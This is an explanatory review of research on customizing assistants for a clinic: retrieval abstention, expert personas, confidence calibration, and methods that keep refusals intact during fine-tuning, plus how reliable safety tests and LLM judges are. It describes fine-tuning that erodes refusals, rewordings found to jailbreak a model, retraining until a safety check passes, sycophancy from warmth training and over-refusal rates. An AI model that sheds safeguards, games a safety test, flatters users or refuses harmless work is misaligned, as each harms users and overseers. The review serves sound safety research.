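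A stricter instruction can produce the opposite behavior. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the researchers told a model to answer only from the passages and gave it three true passages on unrelated subjects. It abstained in all 147 runs, even on questions it could answer from memory. It also did about six points better with no passages at all than with the ones that an ordinary search found. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it gave the right answer without passages and "Not enough information" with them. (The version without passages necessarily had different instructions, so the comparison isn't exact.)

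The two results are easier to reconcile if abstention depends on how closely the passages resemble an answer. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) compared random excerpts with ones that mentioned the right answer but did not address the question. The abstention rate was 30% lower with the second kind. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a typical case. A user asks how much a company raised in December 2018, the search finds text about the company in 2018 but nothing about fundraising, and the model answers anyway.

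The clinic's documents are nearly always relevant but incomplete in this way. If the receptionist tests her assistant by asking about football, it will probably respond that the handbook doesn't cover it. A question about fasting from a patient on insulin is a harder test, because the leaflet on blood tests covers fasting at length but may not mention insulin.

Passages can also be wrong. An outdated leaflet is sufficient by the definition in *Sufficient Context*, because it supplies a plausible answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions and told them to abstain if the passages were missing or misleading. In the misleading version, the researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and mixed that passage with four others that didn't contain the answer. The instruction failed. It was hard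 to follow, because only the model's own knowledge could expose the error. A model has no such knowledge of a clinic's opening hours or prices, so the only remedy is for somebody to keep the leaflets up to date.

Software around the model can help when the passages it is given don't contain the answer. Joren and colleagues added a small separate model that used the main model's confidence and whether the passages were sufficient to decide whether to let an answer through. Among the questions the system answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2% to 10%. They also fine-tuned a small Mistral model to abstain, but although it abstained more, it answered fewer questions correctly. The separate check is the better option for a no-code tool, but the vendor would have to build it.

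### Expert, warm and brief assistants

An instruction such as "You are an experienced family doctor," which the receptionist might add to get better medical answers, can make a model less accurate. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested instructions like this on several models. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

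The same personas raised a judge's scores for written answers on science by 0.60 on a ten-point scale, and also raised scores on some other subjects. The researchers attribute the gain in science to a clearer format that suited the judge, rather than to new knowledge. An expert persona can therefore make an answer look better while making it less likely to be right. Models trained harder to follow system instructions lost more accuracy, which is a problem for no-code tools because they put the builder's persona in those instructions.

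Hu and colleagues measured the models' accuracy but not their confidence. Telling a model to talk like a doctor is unlikely to make it sound less sure. If it sounds equally sure with and without the persona, a loss of 3.6 to 5.3 points in accuracy adds the same amount to its overconfidence.

Friendliness carries a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to be warm became less reliable and more sycophantic, or readier to agree with the user. To make the training answers warmer, the researchers asked for reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings, with every factual detail kept the same, so false statements in those answers probably don't explain the loss of reliability. The clinic's letters to anxious patients probably have the same tone, and fine-tuning on them would teach it to the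 model. Asking for warmth in the instructions may have a smaller effect, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

A request for short answers could do harm by removing caveats. For example, the model might shorten "Most people can take this, but check with us if you have kidney trouble" to "Yes, you can take this." The model may be as uncertain as before, but the patient no longer hears about that uncertainty.

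### Training a model to report its confidence

Fine-tuning can also improve calibration, if that is its purpose. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to state a confidence with each answer. They made the training examples as follows:

1. They asked the model each question ten times and noted its most common answer and the share s of the ten that agreed with it.
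2. They worked out a(s), the fraction of questions with that level of agreement for which the most common answer was right.
3. They wrote an example giving that answer with a confidence of a(s), plus or minus a little random noise so that the model wouldn't just memorize a few values.

The second step matters because models often repeat the same mistake. On hard exam questions, an answer that a model gives eight times out of ten might have only a 35% chance of being right. Skipping that step and training on raw agreement raised expected calibration error on those questions from 0.04 to 0.31.

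The table shows the results of training on three subjects together. The last two columns give the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test questions | In the training subjects? | Calibration error before | After | Right ranked above wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | Yes | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
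| Arithmetic problems | Yes | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Trivia | Yes | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Common misconceptions | No | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Medicine | No | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | No | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The calibration gains on the training subjects look larger than they would in ordinary use. The researchers had removed many of the questions that the model always answered the same way. The remaining questions were harder and made the original model seem more overconfident than it usually is. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains came from changes in the model's stated confidence.

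The gains were smaller on new subjects, and calibration on common misconceptions got worse. The training also did not help with a closely related task, picking which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that task did not help with the first. Training on both reduced the calibration error to 0.15 for medicine and law, but the error on misconceptions was 0.13, still above the original 0.10.

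A builder could not get this from a no-code tool today. Most such tools change only the text given to the model. Even with a tool that offers fine-tuning, the builder would need hundreds or thousands of questions with known correct answers, and a program to ask the model each one ten times. A clinic's letters don't come with correct answers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Steyvers and colleagues used, is also closing.

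Instead, the clinic could fill in a form with questions and their correct answers, and the vendor's software could do the sampling and training. The tool could then send any answer below a chosen confidence level to the front desk, which would help a patient more than reading that the assistant is 62% sure about the dose.

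## Whether fine-tuning can be made safe without losing its benefits

A vendor could offer fine-tuning behind a single button if its software could train the model on the clinic's letters without weakening the model's refusals. The receptionist wouldn't need to know anything about training, and the vendor's test of the finished model would become a second safeguard. Researchers have published more than a dozen methods for training models this way. Most greatly reduce the weakening of refusals in their inventors' own tests, but those tests seldom resemble how a clinic would fine-tune a model.

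### Gentler training settings

Fine-tuning moves the weights in many small steps:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here θ is all the weights, g is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, averaged over a batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The software also needs the number of examples per batch and the number of passes (epochs) through the data. With 400 letters and batches of 16, one pass takes 25 steps.

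Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, cause much of the harm that researchers blame on harmless data. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and tested it on AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The model answered 16.0% of the requests without any of a set of refusal phrases under ordinary settings, and 4.6% under the best settings they found. Lower learning rates and larger batches both helped. The quality of the model's ordinary answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, harmful compliance fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but quality slipped from 4.98 to 4.67.

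To see why step size matters, the researchers added random noise to the model's weights. The model stopped refusing at a noise level that barely affected the quality of its answers. Large steps can therefore change the weights enough to stop a model's refusals while it still seems fully competent.

On other models, the best settings reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. After training on Dolly with these settings, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered 13.3% of the harmful requests (down from 63.5%), and a Phi model of the same size answered 18.3% (down from 49.0%).

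A low learning rate can also stop the model from learning what the builder wants. When Prashant and colleagues taught a Qwen model about their 200 invented authors, ordinary training raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%. A small fixed learning rate raised it only to 65.8%. Their loss-adaptive learning rate reached 83.3% and left the average score on four general tests unchanged, whereas ordinary training lowered that average by 9.6 points. The general tests cover common sense, general knowledge and following instructions, so we can only guess whether the method also preserves refusals.

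Kim, Kwak and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

θ̄ₜ = μ × θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) × θₜ

The average starts at the aligned model's weights, θₜ are the weights after step t, and μ sets how much of the old average to keep. Harmful compliance fell to 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca.

The formula doesn't explain this result. The researchers give μ as 0.1 in their setup and 0.25 in their comparison of values. With either value, the aligned model's share of the average, μᵗ, falls below one in a million within ten steps, so the average would be almost identical to the newest weights. Perhaps their software pulled the model back toward the aligned weights at every step. A vendor would have to find out whether it did before using the method.

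### Mixing in examples of refusals

A vendor can also add its own safety examples, harmful requests paired with refusals, to the builder's file. The training then lowers a combined loss:

L = L_task + λ × L_safe

L_task is the loss on the clinic's letters, L_safe is the loss on the safety examples, and λ sets the weight of L_safe. In tests on Llama-2, mixing in safety examples reduced harmful compliance to 4.8% on Dolly and 9.8% on Alpaca, about as low as good settings did.

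A stricter method, called A-GEM, checks each step against the safety examples. Let g be the gradient (the direction of fastest rise) of the task loss and s the gradient of the safety loss. If g · s is negative, the planned step would make the model worse at refusing, and the software replaces g with

g − (g · s / s · s) × s

which removes the offending part. A-GEM cut harmful compliance on Dolly to 0.6%, the lowest rate in the study's side-by-side comparison of methods. However, the quality score fell from 4.46 to 3.81, and the model's score on a set of complex but harmless requests fell from 80.5 to 67.6.

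Averaging over safety examples can hide failures, since a model might become slightly safer on 95 requests and much less safe on five. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes limiting the share of examples on which safety gets worse, which is closer to what a patient would care about.

### A warning from PsychoSafe

The choice of safety examples matters as much as their number. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wanted models to refuse more helpfully, for instance by acknowledging a person's distress and suggesting a helpline. They wrote 14 sample answers based on psychological practice and matched them to 8,019 unsafe requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on most of these pairs.

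On new requests from the same five areas, the model refused every time, up from 90.6%. It also did perfectly on SORRY-Bench, a broader test with 44 categories of unsafe request, where its harmful compliance fell from 17.1% to zero. But a third test, XSTest, pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones in similar words, and there the results were very different:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
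|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0% | 13.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 17.0% | 3.6% |
| Original model with PsychoSafe instructions | 78.5% | 24.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model less ready to refuse and worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. Its discriminability (d′), a measure from signal detection theory, fell from 1.34 to 0.84.

Barmina and colleagues conclude that the model learned to refuse in its five areas and treated everything else as outside its job. That fits poorly with the perfect score on SORRY-Bench, many of whose 44 categories lie outside those areas. The two tests used different LLM judges, which may explain part of the conflict. One judge could rate a sympathetic reply that offers a helpline but never declines the request as safe, while the other could rate it as compliance. Someone would have to read the answers to know how many of the missing refusals were dangerous.

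The fine-tuned model also had faults that don't depend on this. It treated some factual questions as crises, suggested the wrong kind of help, and at times mistook victims for perpetrators. A clinic would soon switch off an assistant that answered a question about a missed tablet with a suicide helpline. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 84.4% to 80.2%.

Putting the same advice in the system instructions worked better. The original model refused more of both kinds of request, and its discriminability was almost the same as under a plain "helpful assistant" instruction (1.50 against 1.49). A vendor that mixes refusals into the training data should therefore cover many subjects and include properly answered harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A builder who adds a few dozen kindly worded refusals to her own file could do more harm than good.

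### Protecting the part of the model that refuses

A vendor can restrict which parts of the model fine-tuning may change, instead of adding more refusals to the training data. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues observed that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. They proposed a fine-tuning loss that keeps the probabilities of those words close to the aligned model's and lets later words change more freely.

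Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, applied the same idea to the model's internal state. Their method has three steps:

1. Find a few directions in the aligned model's internal state that control refusals.
2. Freeze all the weights and train small add-on modules that edit the internal state as the model runs.
3. Penalize any edit that moves the state along the refusal directions.

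The loss is

L = L_task + λ × average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²

where h is the state before an edit, h̃ is the state after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions. The modules can change everything else at no penalty.

The main experiments used ten harmful training examples, which no clinic would supply, but the researchers also tested harmless data. For Llama-3.1-8B they compared ordinary LoRA with RefusalGuard:

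| Harmless training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General requests (OpenOrca) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Giving up about two points of accuracy to avoid a 30-point rise in harmful compliance seems worthwhile, but the LoRA figures behind that comparison are suspiciously bad. When Cao and colleagues trained the same model with LoRA on the same arithmetic and medical datasets, it answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The two teams used different requests and judges, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. If harsh training settings caused most of that rise, a vendor could have avoided it by choosing better settings, without RefusalGuard.

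Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, protect the weights themselves. Freezing the weights that matter most for refusals works poorly, they argue, because each weight also does other jobs and the ability to refuse is spread over many of them. Their method, WSR-Tune, therefore rewrites each weight matrix W as

W̃ = W × U

The columns of U are the main directions in which the layer's input varies while the model reads harmful requests and refusals. In this form, refusal depends mostly on fewer numbers. The software freezes the numbers most important for refusal and trains the rest.

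After ordinary fine-tuning, a safety-trained Llama-2-7B answered 53.8% of harmful requests in a test that included both plain and disguised ones. Freezing 10% of the original weights during fine-tuning reduced the rate to 34.0%, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4%. With WSR-Tune, freezing 10% reduced the rate to 14.7%, which is a clear improvement but still high.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically against relying on protected directions. Early steps may avoid the directions that matter for refusals, but the curvature of the loss gradually bends training back toward them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times as much harm. RefusalGuard should slow this drift because it applies its penalty at every step, but it measures the refusal directions only once, before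 training. In one series of runs, harmful compliance rose from 7% to 12% over 1,000 steps with RefusalGuard and to 41% without it. A short run on 400 letters might end before this drift matters, but a run on 50,000 support tickets could be long enough.

### Leaving the safety text out of training

In 2024, Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues suggested a much simpler precaution that changes only the text around the training examples:

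1. Fine-tune the model on the builder's examples without any safety text in the system instructions.
2. Add the safety text when people use the finished model.

If the safety text is included during training, it appears hundreds of times next to direct, helpful answers, and the model may learn to ignore it. Adding the text only after training preserves more of its effect. This would suit a no-code tool, because the vendor already controls the hidden part of the instructions and could leave the text out during training and add it afterward without involving the receptionist.

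Guo and colleagues showed that text alone can make a damaged model safer. They made a damaged Llama model start its answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Unsafe answers fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained on 10,000 refusals before the damage, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one trained on only 256. A vendor couldn't begin every answer that way, because patients asking about parking would also get an apology, so it would first need a way to pick out the harmful requests.

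### Repairing the model afterward

Fine-tuned models seem to keep most of their ability to recognize what is harmful, so a vendor could let the training run normally and restore the refusals afterward. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, suspected that a newly trained skill suppresses the model's refusals. To test this, they took models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning and switched off the neurons that matter most for reasoning but not for safety. The models became much safer, while switching off a random 20% of neurons had no such effect.

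A model without its reasoning neurons is no use to anyone, but it can serve as a guide. Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA matrices to lower

L = α × [ (1 − t/2T) × L_align + (t/2T) × L_retain ]

L_align measures how far the model's internal state on harmful requests is from the pruned model's. L_retain measures how far its internal state on specialist material has moved since the repair began. t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α scales the whole loss. The repair concentrates on safety at first and gives both goals equal weight by the end.

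For a medical version of Llama-3-8B, compliance with harmful requests on the JailbreakBench test fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. For a financial model, compliance fell from 47% to 3%. Four reasoning models went from 23% to 45% compliance down to 0% or 1%, and lost at most two points on arithmetic. By comparison, training the same four on 50,000 safe answers lowered their arithmetic scores by 13 to 25 points and left them less safe.

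The researchers used JailbreakBench to decide how many neurons to switch off, so those rates probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. They also used material from AdvBench, another of their tests, to choose the neurons. The fairest evidence comes from XSTest, which they didn't use in the setup. On that test, the four reasoning models' rates of harmful responses fell from 8–27% to 2–5%.

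Guo and colleagues repaired lightly trained models with ten ordinary refusal examples, and needed only 50 for models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The models kept their general knowledge, although one version lost more than ten points on a test of yes-or-no questions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also starts from the view that fine-tuning displaces refusals without erasing them. Its method selectively raises the model's loss on harmful material.

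Repair appeals to vendors because they can apply it after any kind of training. But PsychoSafe is a reason to also test the repaired model on requests that weren't used to repair it.

### What the protection costs

The table gives the main results on harmless or specialist data. Only the first four rows can be compared with one another, because they use the same model, training data and test.

| Method | Model and training data | Harmful compliance without it | With it | Task score without it | With it |
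|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 4.46 of 10 | 4.89 |
| Safety examples | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.8% | 4.46 of 10 | 4.30 |
| A-GEM | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 0.6% | 4.46 of 10 | 3.81 |
| Weight averaging | Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 2.7% | 4.46 of 10 | 4.33 |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 35% | 4% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| SafeReAct | Llama-3-8B, medical data | 66% | 6% | 77% | 74% |

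The "without it" columns show a model after ordinary training, not the aligned model, so a large fall may mean either that a method works well or that the ordinary training was unusually destructive. *WSR-Tune*'s results don't belong in the table because they mix plain and disguised requests.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that safety and capability limit each other, to a degree that depends partly on how similar the datasets are. Kim, Kwak and colleagues blame poor settings for most of the loss. Both could be right, because the limit matters only when fine-tuning is already close to it. When Asif and Mohammadi Amiri gradually strengthened RefusalGuard's penalty, harmful compliance first fell from 41% to 17%, while task performance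 fell by half a point. Reducing harmful compliance further to 7%, the aligned model's rate, lowered task performance by another 2.7 points.

Over-refusal is a more likely hidden drawback, and few of the researchers tested for it properly. In the Llama-2 tests, the best settings lowered the score on complex harmless requests from 80.5 to 74.8, while weight averaging kept it at 80.0. After repair with SafeReAct, the reasoning models refused 3% to 4% of harmless requests, up from 2% to 3%. The SafeReAct researchers counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, and they didn't report a figure for the medical model, which is the one a clinic would most want. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri didn't measure over-refusal at all. A clinic would probably notice an assistant that refused to discuss sedatives sooner than a two-point drop in accuracy on exam questions.

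The computing required shouldn't deter a vendor. SafeReAct takes 300 training steps on a single high-end graphics processor. Weight averaging needs a second copy of the weights, about 16 GB for an 8-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. RefusalGuard and WSR-Tune need some preparation, but a vendor could do it once for each aligned model and reuse it for every customer. Searching for good settings takes more computing if the best ones depend on the customer's data. Trying four learning rates, three batch sizes and three different numbers of passes through the data would take 36 training runs for one clinic.

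The biggest weakness in the evidence is that no outside team appears to have replicated RefusalGuard, WSR-Tune or SafeReAct, which all date from 2026. Results for LoRA, a much older technique, show why replication matters. Kim, Kwak and colleagues found that LoRA kept Llama-2's harmful compliance at 3.7% after training on Dolly, which would make it an excellent safe default. But Cao and colleagues used LoRA on the same dataset with newer models and measured a median rise of 22 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one group of settings, and that they disagree on whether more passes through the data make a model more or less harmful.

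No vendor is publicly known to use these methods on customers' models. OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides describe checks before and after training but no protective changes to the training itself. The companies may make such changes without announcing them. The settings study's lead author works at Microsoft Research, but she did the work during an internship at Oxford, so it isn't evidence about Microsoft's products.

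### A fair comparison

A team with no method of its own to promote could settle much of this by testing every method on the same aligned models, including at least one current frontier model, with the same files from real builders, such as the clinic's letters. The most important comparison would be against ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen settings, because a method that beats only careless training isn't worth adding to a tool.

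The team would have to choose each method's settings before the final test, using requests that don't appear in it. Otherwise the team would repeat the problem with SafeReAct and JailbreakBench. It would also have to compare methods at equal task performance, since a model that has barely learned the clinic's style will keep its refusals. Ratings from clinic staff could measure that style better than an exam score.

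The comparison would take 540 training runs to cover six methods, three models, three builders' files, two amounts of data and five random seeds. If each trained model answered 770 harmful requests and 770 harmless ones that resemble them, the judges would have about 830,000 answers to label. That is a large job for a university but a modest one for a vendor. Researchers could also ask the same models questions with known answers to measure calibration, which these methods aren't designed to protect.

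A vendor could reasonably build a method into its no-code tool if the method kept the rise in harmful compliance below two points on every file and with every seed, without making the model refuse more harmless requests or write noticeably worse letters. The vendor would keep its safety test to catch rare failures. If the methods worked only by making the model refuse more patients or learn less from the letters, the receptionist would do better to paste a few sample letters into her instructions.

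## Whether a passed safety test can be trusted

Nearly every safeguard discussed so far, from the vendor's release check to protective training, relies on a safety test. A pass means little if the same assistant could fail that test tomorrow, or if the test leaves out what patients ask.

### How much scores vary between runs

In 2025, researchers at Canada's National Research Council wanted to compare ways of protecting fine-tuned models, but found they first had to check whether safety scores were repeatable. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, they used LoRA to train two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly. Each run made five passes through 14,624 examples, and they saved the model after every pass. They repeated each run with five random seeds. They also did a set of runs on answers that Llama itself had written, which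 brought the total to 150 saved versions.

The test was SORRY-Bench, whose 440 unsafe requests range from insults to unqualified medical advice. A small language model trained for the purpose judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. The researchers collected answers at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At zero, a model always picks the most probable word.

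Fine-tuning on Alpaca or Dolly substantially raised harmful compliance in both models with every seed, but the size of the increase varied. The widest gap between seeds came after four passes through Dolly, when Llama answered 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap is probably due to chance. If each of 440 answers had an independent 78% chance of being harmful, the highest and lowest of five equally safe models would typically differ by about 5 points, and the widest gap among many such comparisons would usually be larger. But the 138-model study found gaps of up to 26 points between seeds, which random variation in the answers can't explain.

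Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 slightly increased Llama's average harmful compliance and made no clear difference to Mistral's. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a team with only one Llama model could have concluded the opposite. Training for more passes through the data either raised harmful compliance further or left it at its higher level. Qi and colleagues, however, had earlier reported a small fall from one pass to five.

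Testing the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7 also gave different scores each time, and the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user on one try and wrote racist abuse on another.

Llama stayed much safer when it was trained on its own answers to the same questions. Most of the loss of safety therefore seems to come from the new content rather than from the training process itself.

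In a smaller experiment, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same data through OpenAI's service. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds protections during training or while the model is running. Yet despite its better score, the version trained on Dolly produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult of a kind they had not seen from the original model.

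*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how consistently four models without extra training respond to the same harmful request. Each model answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, a single answer matched the request's most common label 92.5% of the time.

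Much of this instability came from requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of Llama's 20 answers got the same label. None of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable, which is somewhat reassuring for a clinic, though 15 requests is a small sample.

Variation between training runs also makes a pass less convincing if it follows several failures. Suppose one training run in five produces a model that passes the vendor's test. A builder who keeps retraining on the same letters has a 67% chance of a pass within five runs (1 − 0.8⁵). Some of the models that passed would be safer than the ones that failed, but others would have passed by chance.

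### How many requests a test needs

If an assistant answers a fraction p of harmful requests, a test of n harmful requests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of finding no failure. If the assistant answers 1% of harmful requests, a test of 100 has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of finding none.

| Harmful requests tested | Chance of missing a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 5% rate | Highest rate consistent with no failures |
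|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 14% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | Almost zero | 1.0% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives a good approximation for all but the shortest tests. A perfect score on 300 requests therefore supports the claim that the assistant answers fewer than about 1% of similar requests, but not that it answers none. The calculation is valid only if the requests are independent. Thirty questions reworded ten times each provide much less information than 300 different ones.

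Comparing two versions takes more requests than the clean scores suggest. The usual formula for the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 1% from 5% takes about 280 requests for each version, or about 330 with an exact test, which suits such small counts better.

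A small test can detect a large drop in safety. In the clinic's invented results, mishandled urgent cases rose from 1 in 20 to 9 in 20, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred tests. The receptionist's afternoon of testing could therefore reveal the effect of the instruction "Always answer, never send people elsewhere", but passing the test wouldn't show that her assistant was as safe as the original.

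### How the judge changes the result

Trusting a passed safety test assumes that somebody can say which answers count as failures. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested that assumption by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the instructions to the judge. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged all the answers under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm.

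The measured rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the judge's instructions could alone more than double the rate, which was 15.3% when they addressed the judge as a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when similar instructions called it a "seasoned content safety specialist". Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to the truth.

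Requests for copyrighted text again account for most of the problem. They made up a quarter of the list, and their measured rate changed by 39.6 points, while no other category's rate changed by more than 5.4. For a clinic, the wording of the judge's instructions therefore matters less than Zhang's overall figures suggest, although a 5-point change could still decide whether a model passes.

Changing the whole scoring method can make a much bigger difference. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored the answers to each of five safety tests with the judges and criteria of all five. One test's own scoring, which used an old judge model, labeled 97% of the answers to its requests unsafe. Another test's scoring, which required specific harmful details, labeled about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Among the 13 models compared, the clearly safe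 and clearly unsafe ones mostly kept their ranks across scoring methods. Ranks shifted most for models fine-tuned for a specialty, including the medical model Meditron3, which moved over a range of six positions.

Judges agree well on some questions. Cao and colleagues' main findings held with either of their two judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person checked 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels and agreed closely with the judge on whether the answers gave useful harmful content. Agreement was 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

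LLM judges agree much less about safety on questions closer to a clinic's work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' ratings of two groups of answers. The first group responded to requests involving violence, self-harm or crime, and the second gave advice in regulated fields or made decisions about people. In English, the judges' agreement on whether an answer was safe was 0.60 for the first group and −0.04, slightly worse than chance, for the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the second group unsafe on the grounds that such advice was inappropriate for a language model, while the other judges accepted far more of it. A vendor that adds a "medical advice" category to its test would partly be measuring whether its judge accepts any medical advice from an assistant.

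More specific criteria would probably help. "Does the answer tell the parent to seek medical help today?" leaves a judge less to interpret than "Is this answer safe?", but someone with medical knowledge has to write the more specific question.

### What the requests leave out

A safety test with many requests can still miss harmful answers if the requests don't resemble what users ask. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a widely used list of test requests, and found that several separate tendencies predicted models' answers far better than a single tendency to refuse. A model can therefore score well on average and still be weak in one area. For example, an assistant that refuses to help with weapons may still help someone alter a prescription.

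Most standard tests also leave out the builder's instructions and documents, and testing the model without them can make the customized version seem safer or less safe than it is. An and colleagues took harmful requests that Llama-3-8B refused and searched for rewordings that it would answer. Most of the rewordings that worked without documents failed once the model was also given retrieved passages. A tester who reused those rewordings would have concluded that adding documents made the model safer, but tests with plainly worded questions showed that it made the model less safe.

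Many of the questions that produced unsafe answers when the model had no documents also did so when it had them, and the documents added new failures. A clinic could therefore start with an existing list of such questions, as long as it tests them on the finished assistant and adds questions about its own leaflets.

Safety tests can also miss problems that arise in long conversations. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of existing tests, 68% of them use a single request and answer. But a worried parent is likely to ask several questions, and assistants told to play a character behave differently as a conversation goes on. A tester can partly check for this by asking the important question after five or ten ordinary ones.

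Tests in English may also miss failures in other languages, and those failures are harder to judge. In one example from the study of six judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted an English answer that lacked a warning but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one. A clinic with many Hindi-speaking patients would need to test in Hindi and have a Hindi speaker read the answers.

Testing whether the assistant refuses harmful requests won't reveal confident errors, because a patient can ask an ordinary question about fasting and get a wrong answer. To find these errors, the tester needs to ask questions with known answers, including some that the clinic's documents don't cover, and record whether the assistant admits that it doesn't know.

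### What careful testing can fix

Supporters of testing can reply that most of these problems have ordinary fixes. The tester can send the same requests to the aligned model and the customized assistant, repeat the tests, keep the judge's instructions fixed, and use the real documents and settings.

Testing both versions on the same requests prevents one from getting harder requests by chance. Suppose the customized assistant answers the 1% of requests that the aligned model answered, plus another 4%. A tester who compares only the requests where the versions differ would need to try about 200 requests in all for an 80% chance of detecting the change, instead of 280 to 330. The reduction is smaller if answers vary randomly between tries.

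Repetition helps with that randomness, but it can't replace a longer list. If a test has n requests and runs each one k times, the variance of the measured rate is

[V + W / k] / n

Test results vary partly because an assistant is more likely to answer some requests than others, and partly because it may respond differently to the same request on different tries. More tries per request reduce only the second kind of variation. If an assistant always answers the same 1% of possible requests and refuses the rest, running 30 requests ten times each reveals no more than running them once. But if it answers a particular request one time in 20, ten tries raise the chance of catching it from 5% to 40%. Larsen recommends one try at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

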